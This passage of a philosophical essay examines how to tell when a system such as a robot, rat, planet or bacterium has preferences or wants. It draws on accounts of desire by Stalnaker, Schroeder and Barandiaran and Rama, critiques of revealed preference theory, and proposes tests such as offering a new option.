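In the 2009 discussion about planets, one participant proposed defining what a system "could" and "should" do by looking inside the system. What it "could" do is the set of actions it considers while making a decision, and what it "should" do depends on the preferences it uses to select among them. This works even if the laws of physics determine the decision. For example, a robot might list three routes, compare their lengths on a map two at a time, and take whichever route is left at the end. In this sense it could take any of the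 three, even if its program and map determine which one it takes.

As stated, the proposal assumes what we want to define, because it describes an agent as picking the action that "best satisfies its preferences". It also brings back optimality. We can avoid both problems by saying only that the system compares options and that the result of the comparison affects what it does. The comparison rule needn't be complete or transitive. If the rule is cyclic, the robot's route will depend on which pair of options it compares first.

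This definition allows for some kinds of error. If the map is out of date, the robot may take a longer route than it should by its own rule, and if its wheels slip, it may leave the route it selected. But if a programmer accidentally reversed the rule, so that the robot always selected the longer route, then by this definition it should take the longest route. To call the reversal a fault, we need a norm from somewhere else, such as the programmer's intentions.

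Under the definition, a thermostat has no preferences, because it responds to a reading without considering the alternative. *E. coli* probably has none either, because it doesn't seem to represent several directions and select one.

One objection is that even a rock could be considering options. A rock constantly exchanges heat and electrons with its surroundings, so it passes through many states. We could let one state stand for "go left", the next for "go right", and a third for "left is better". With a suitable code, we could read any decision into the rock's states.

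The reply is that the rock's code has to grow with the number of decisions we want to read from it. Suppose we want 1,000 decisions, each among four actions. Each decision takes two bits to record, so together they take 2,000. Since the rock's states have no systematic connection with the decisions, the code must in effect contain all 2,000 bits, which means we have supplied the decisions ourselves. For the robot, we need to learn only once how its memory represents routes, and we can then read its next decision without adding to the code.

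This answers the objection about rocks, but it doesn't exclude everything without preferences. It came from the participant who counted planets as agents, and planets still qualify because short laws specify what they would do under other conditions. We can exclude them by also requiring the system to have a separate state for each option it considers, where changing one of those states could change which option it selects. The robot has a state for each route, including those it rejects, while a planet has no states that represent the orbits it doesn't follow.

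Another participant doubted that anyone could yet make such judgements precise, and suggested that our interpretation of a rock would depend entirely on our first guess. With a person, different first guesses might lead to the same preferences. This conjecture gives us another way to distinguish preferences we discover from those we make up.

### Wanting as a disposition and as a guide to learning

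An animal may want something without comparing it with anything else. The usual theory treats a want as a disposition to act, and *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version. By his definition, you want something if you are inclined to do what would probably get it if your beliefs were correct. Someone who looks for milk in an empty refrigerator wants milk, because looking there would probably get her some if she were right about where it was.

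By this definition, the stimulated rats wanted the rod. They climbed over a barrier to reach it, which makes sense if they believed it was on the other side. It doesn't matter that the rod hurt them, or that the attraction mostly disappeared when the laser was off, because dispositions can be harmful and can come and go.

But the philosopher Graham Oddie discusses a troubling parallel to the rats. A demon puts a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. The man satisfies Stalnaker's definition, yet he doesn't seem to want the radios on. An outside device produced his disposition, as it did the rats'. However, the rats overcame an obstacle and sought out cues that went with the rod, whereas the man may do nothing about a radio that is out of reach. This is some reason to attribute a desire only to the rats, but the difference would disappear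 if the demon improved the chip so that the man pursued radios in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a related difficulty, using an example from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and his nerves then make him serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid attributing that desire to him by defining desires as states whose function is to produce action, since producing double faults isn't the function of the player's belief.

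On this version, the rat wants the rod even though something has gone wrong in its brain and it should not have acquired the want. Suppose its motivational system has the function of making it pursue whatever the brain marks as worth pursuing. When the laser causes the brain to mark the rod, the resulting state has the function of getting the rat to the rod. The want depends on a norm for part of the brain, not on what is good for the rat.

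Fred Dretske holds that an animal's desires determine which outcomes reinforce its behaviour. Timothy Schroeder goes further and says that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his view, a mouse wants cheese if finding cheese makes it more likely to repeat the turns that led there, and a representation of cheese drives this learning. The desire usually affects how the mouse acts and feels, but these effects do not make it a desire.

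This account is harder to apply to the rats. If representations of touching the rod strengthened whatever a rat had just done, the rat wanted to touch it. But the laser may have done the strengthening, and the rod may just have been present. Some of the rats wouldn't work for the laser alone, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. However, the rats lost their attraction to the rod without the laser, which suggests that the rod had little lasting power to reinforce anything. So the rats may have had a disposition to pursue the rod without the kind of desire that Schroeder describes. An experimenter could test this by checking whether touching the rod made a rat more likely to repeat some unrelated action.

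The learning account also implies, surprisingly, that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could learn in the right way. Its defenders can reply, as Millikan did about functions, that they want to find out what desire is, not to match our intuitions about imaginary cases. The account has an advantage when the effects of a desire fluctuate. A tired parent may do less for a child than a rested one, without caring any less about the child's welfare. If desires are dispositions to act, it is hard to explain why the parent's desire hasn't weakened.

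We can get from wants to preferences by considering wants that conflict. Suppose an animal wants both X and Y, and believes it can get either by a separate action but not both. On the usual account of the strength of desires, it wants X more if it is disposed to act on its desire for X rather than its desire for Y, all else being equal. This account doesn't need utility, and it allows an animal to have two wants without a settled disposition to favour either. However, a smoker may act on her craving for a cigarette and still prefer, all things considered, not to smoke. Philosophers call her liking for the taste a partial preference, and distinguish it from her total preference, which is based on everything she cares about.

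### Norms that habits create

A craving such as the smoker's may not help her to survive, but it can keep itself going. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama proposed that habits of perception and action can give an animal norms of its own, beyond those of its metabolism. Each time you repeat a habit, you strengthen the connections in the brain and muscles that make you likely to repeat it, so the habit depends on its own repetition as a cell depends on its own chemistry.

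Barandiaran and Rama think that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but an animal has many habits, which support or interfere with one another. To take a drink from the refrigerator, you have to keep your balance, reach for the handle and open your hand at the right moment. Each movement depends on the others going well. On their account, the whole web of habits gives the animal an identity, and an action can help or harm that web even if it makes no difference to the animal's survival.

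They place goals between particular habits and the maintenance of the whole web. Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can try the pantry, a shop or a café for the drink. If none of them has any, the guest can't have ginger ale and must find another way of feeling at home at the party.

Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors, but deny that every attractor is a goal, because then the ultimate goal of every animal would be to die. They require the goal to shape the behaviour from the start, so someone who happens to find a fifty-euro note wasn't walking down the street in order to find it. Besides persistence and plasticity, they require failure to have consequences, which rules out a washing machine that repeats its cycle forever. An animal that fails might adjust what it does, try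 something else, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense given the rest of its life.

They test the proposal on a mistake infants make between about eight and twelve months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it there each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A. Infants are more likely to make the mistake after more trials at A, but they do significantly better if they are allowed to stand for the search at B instead of sitting.

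Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake as a failure of coordination. The infant's habit of reaching pulls it towards A, while its memory of where the adult put the toy pulls it towards B. Reaching for A continues the habit but doesn't get the toy. This explanation has an advantage over one based only on survival, because it lets us say that the infant has made a mistake without supposing that its life depends on the toy or that its ancestors left more offspring by finding toys.

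But it is less clear why keeping a web of habits going should be a norm. We can say that smoking harms the web if it makes the smoker too breathless for her other habits. But suppose someone deliberately abandons most of their habits to start a new life. If the norm is to maintain the old web, they are failing, though they may be getting what they want. Barandiaran and Rama could count the new habits as a continuation of the same web, but they would then need to say how much change the web can survive.

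The proposal also doesn't fully explain preference. The guest has several ways of finding a drink, but trying the pantry before the café doesn't show that the guest prefers the pantry's ginger ale, because the pantry may just be closer. To explain why the guest would rather have ginger ale than iced tea, we still need an account of how the guest compares them.

### What choices reveal

We might define a system's preferences as patterns in its choices, to avoid questions about what goes on inside it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes this definition as the core of revealed preference theory and argues against reviving the theory. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) contrasts the view that preferences are redescriptions of dispositions to behave with the view that they are real states that, like electrons, we can't observe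 directly. Dietrich and List consider the first view the orthodoxy in economics, whereas the encyclopedia entry says that economists have largely not adopted it. An argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman could explain the disagreement. He argues that some economists say they define preferences by choices, but that in practice economists treat preferences as states that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs.

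Hausman's main objection is that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the chooser believes. If a woman takes a glass of water instead of a glass of lemonade because she has mistaken one for the other, her choice shows that she prefers lemonade. McGregor and colleagues cite Hausman on a similar point, and add that we also can't infer beliefs from behaviour without knowing what the agent values.

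We can make progress by changing what she knows. If we let her taste both drinks and she then takes the glass on the right, we have good evidence that she wanted lemonade. But this assumes that tasting corrected her belief and didn't change her preference. That assumption is reasonable given what we know about people. For an unfamiliar system, we would need independent evidence of what it represents.

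Beck also discusses a causal argument against defining preferences as patterns of choice. We usually explain choices by preferences, but a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up. If "she prefers lemonade" meant only that she usually takes lemonade, it wouldn't explain why she took it today.

### Two practical checks

*Dimensions of Desire* (2008) points out a similar problem with the claim that people always act on their strongest desires. If we measure the strength of a desire by what the person ends up doing, the claim is trivial, and we can't know what someone desires until they act. To be useful, a statement about what someone desires has to commit us to something before they act.

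One way to check this is to offer the system a new option. If someone says that the stimulated rats want the rod, an experimenter could add a second rod, identical but not electrified, and switch on the laser near either one. Once the rats have tried both, they should favour the electrified rod if they want the shocks, and the other if they want to touch the rod and only put up with the shocks. A utility function fitted only to the rats' earlier movements would not predict which they favour.

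The prediction must also differ from what we would expect without attributing a preference. Dennett's lectern, for example, wouldn't leave through an open door, but we would predict that anyway because it can't move on its own. Whether the system can detect the new option also matters, because a rat that ignores food in a sealed box may not know the food is there.

New options can also help us find incomplete preferences. The traveller has to go somewhere, so if she picks the sea, we can't tell whether she prefers it, is indifferent, or can't compare it with the mountains. If we add a small bonus first to one holiday and then to the other, and neither bonus determines her choice, she probably isn't indifferent. Someone who is bad at noticing small differences could respond the same way, so we would need a series of bonuses, as with breakfast and the nightclub.

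Another check is whether we can use the attribution to predict what help the system would welcome. A participant in the 2009 discussion gave this as a reason to accept that people can want the impossible. An unexpected opportunity may make it possible, and others can prepare to help only if they already know what the person wants. The planet's supposed preference for following its orbit fails this check. If we pushed the planet into a new orbit, the preference would change to match, so nothing we did could help or hinder it.

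We often describe what a person wants in less detail than we need to. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe a woman who says she wants to drink milk but leaves the spoiled milk in the refrigerator. They argue that she does want to drink milk, but that only certain ways of drinking it would satisfy her. Someone who brought her spoiled milk would be giving her what she asked for but not helping her. They use her dispositions as evidence of what would satisfy her, so we can learn more about what she wants by seeing which kinds of milk she would drink.

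Welcome help isn't always beneficial. Removing the barrier would have helped the stimulated rats get what they wanted, while switching off the laser would have spared them the shocks. In the model cell, we can calculate how much extra food would be beneficial, but the calculation doesn't show that the cell would welcome it.

A marble passes a crude version of this check. If you hold it against the side of a bowl, we can predict that it will reach the bottom when you let go. It does worse with a new option. If it preferred lower places, we would expect it to move to a deeper hollow just outside the bowl, but it stays where it is. A bacterium does little better. If a barren strip separates it from a richer patch of sugar, it has no gradient to follow across the strip and will reach the patch only by chance. It needs sugar, and fails if it doesn't find any, but we have little reason to say that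 it prefers the richer patch.
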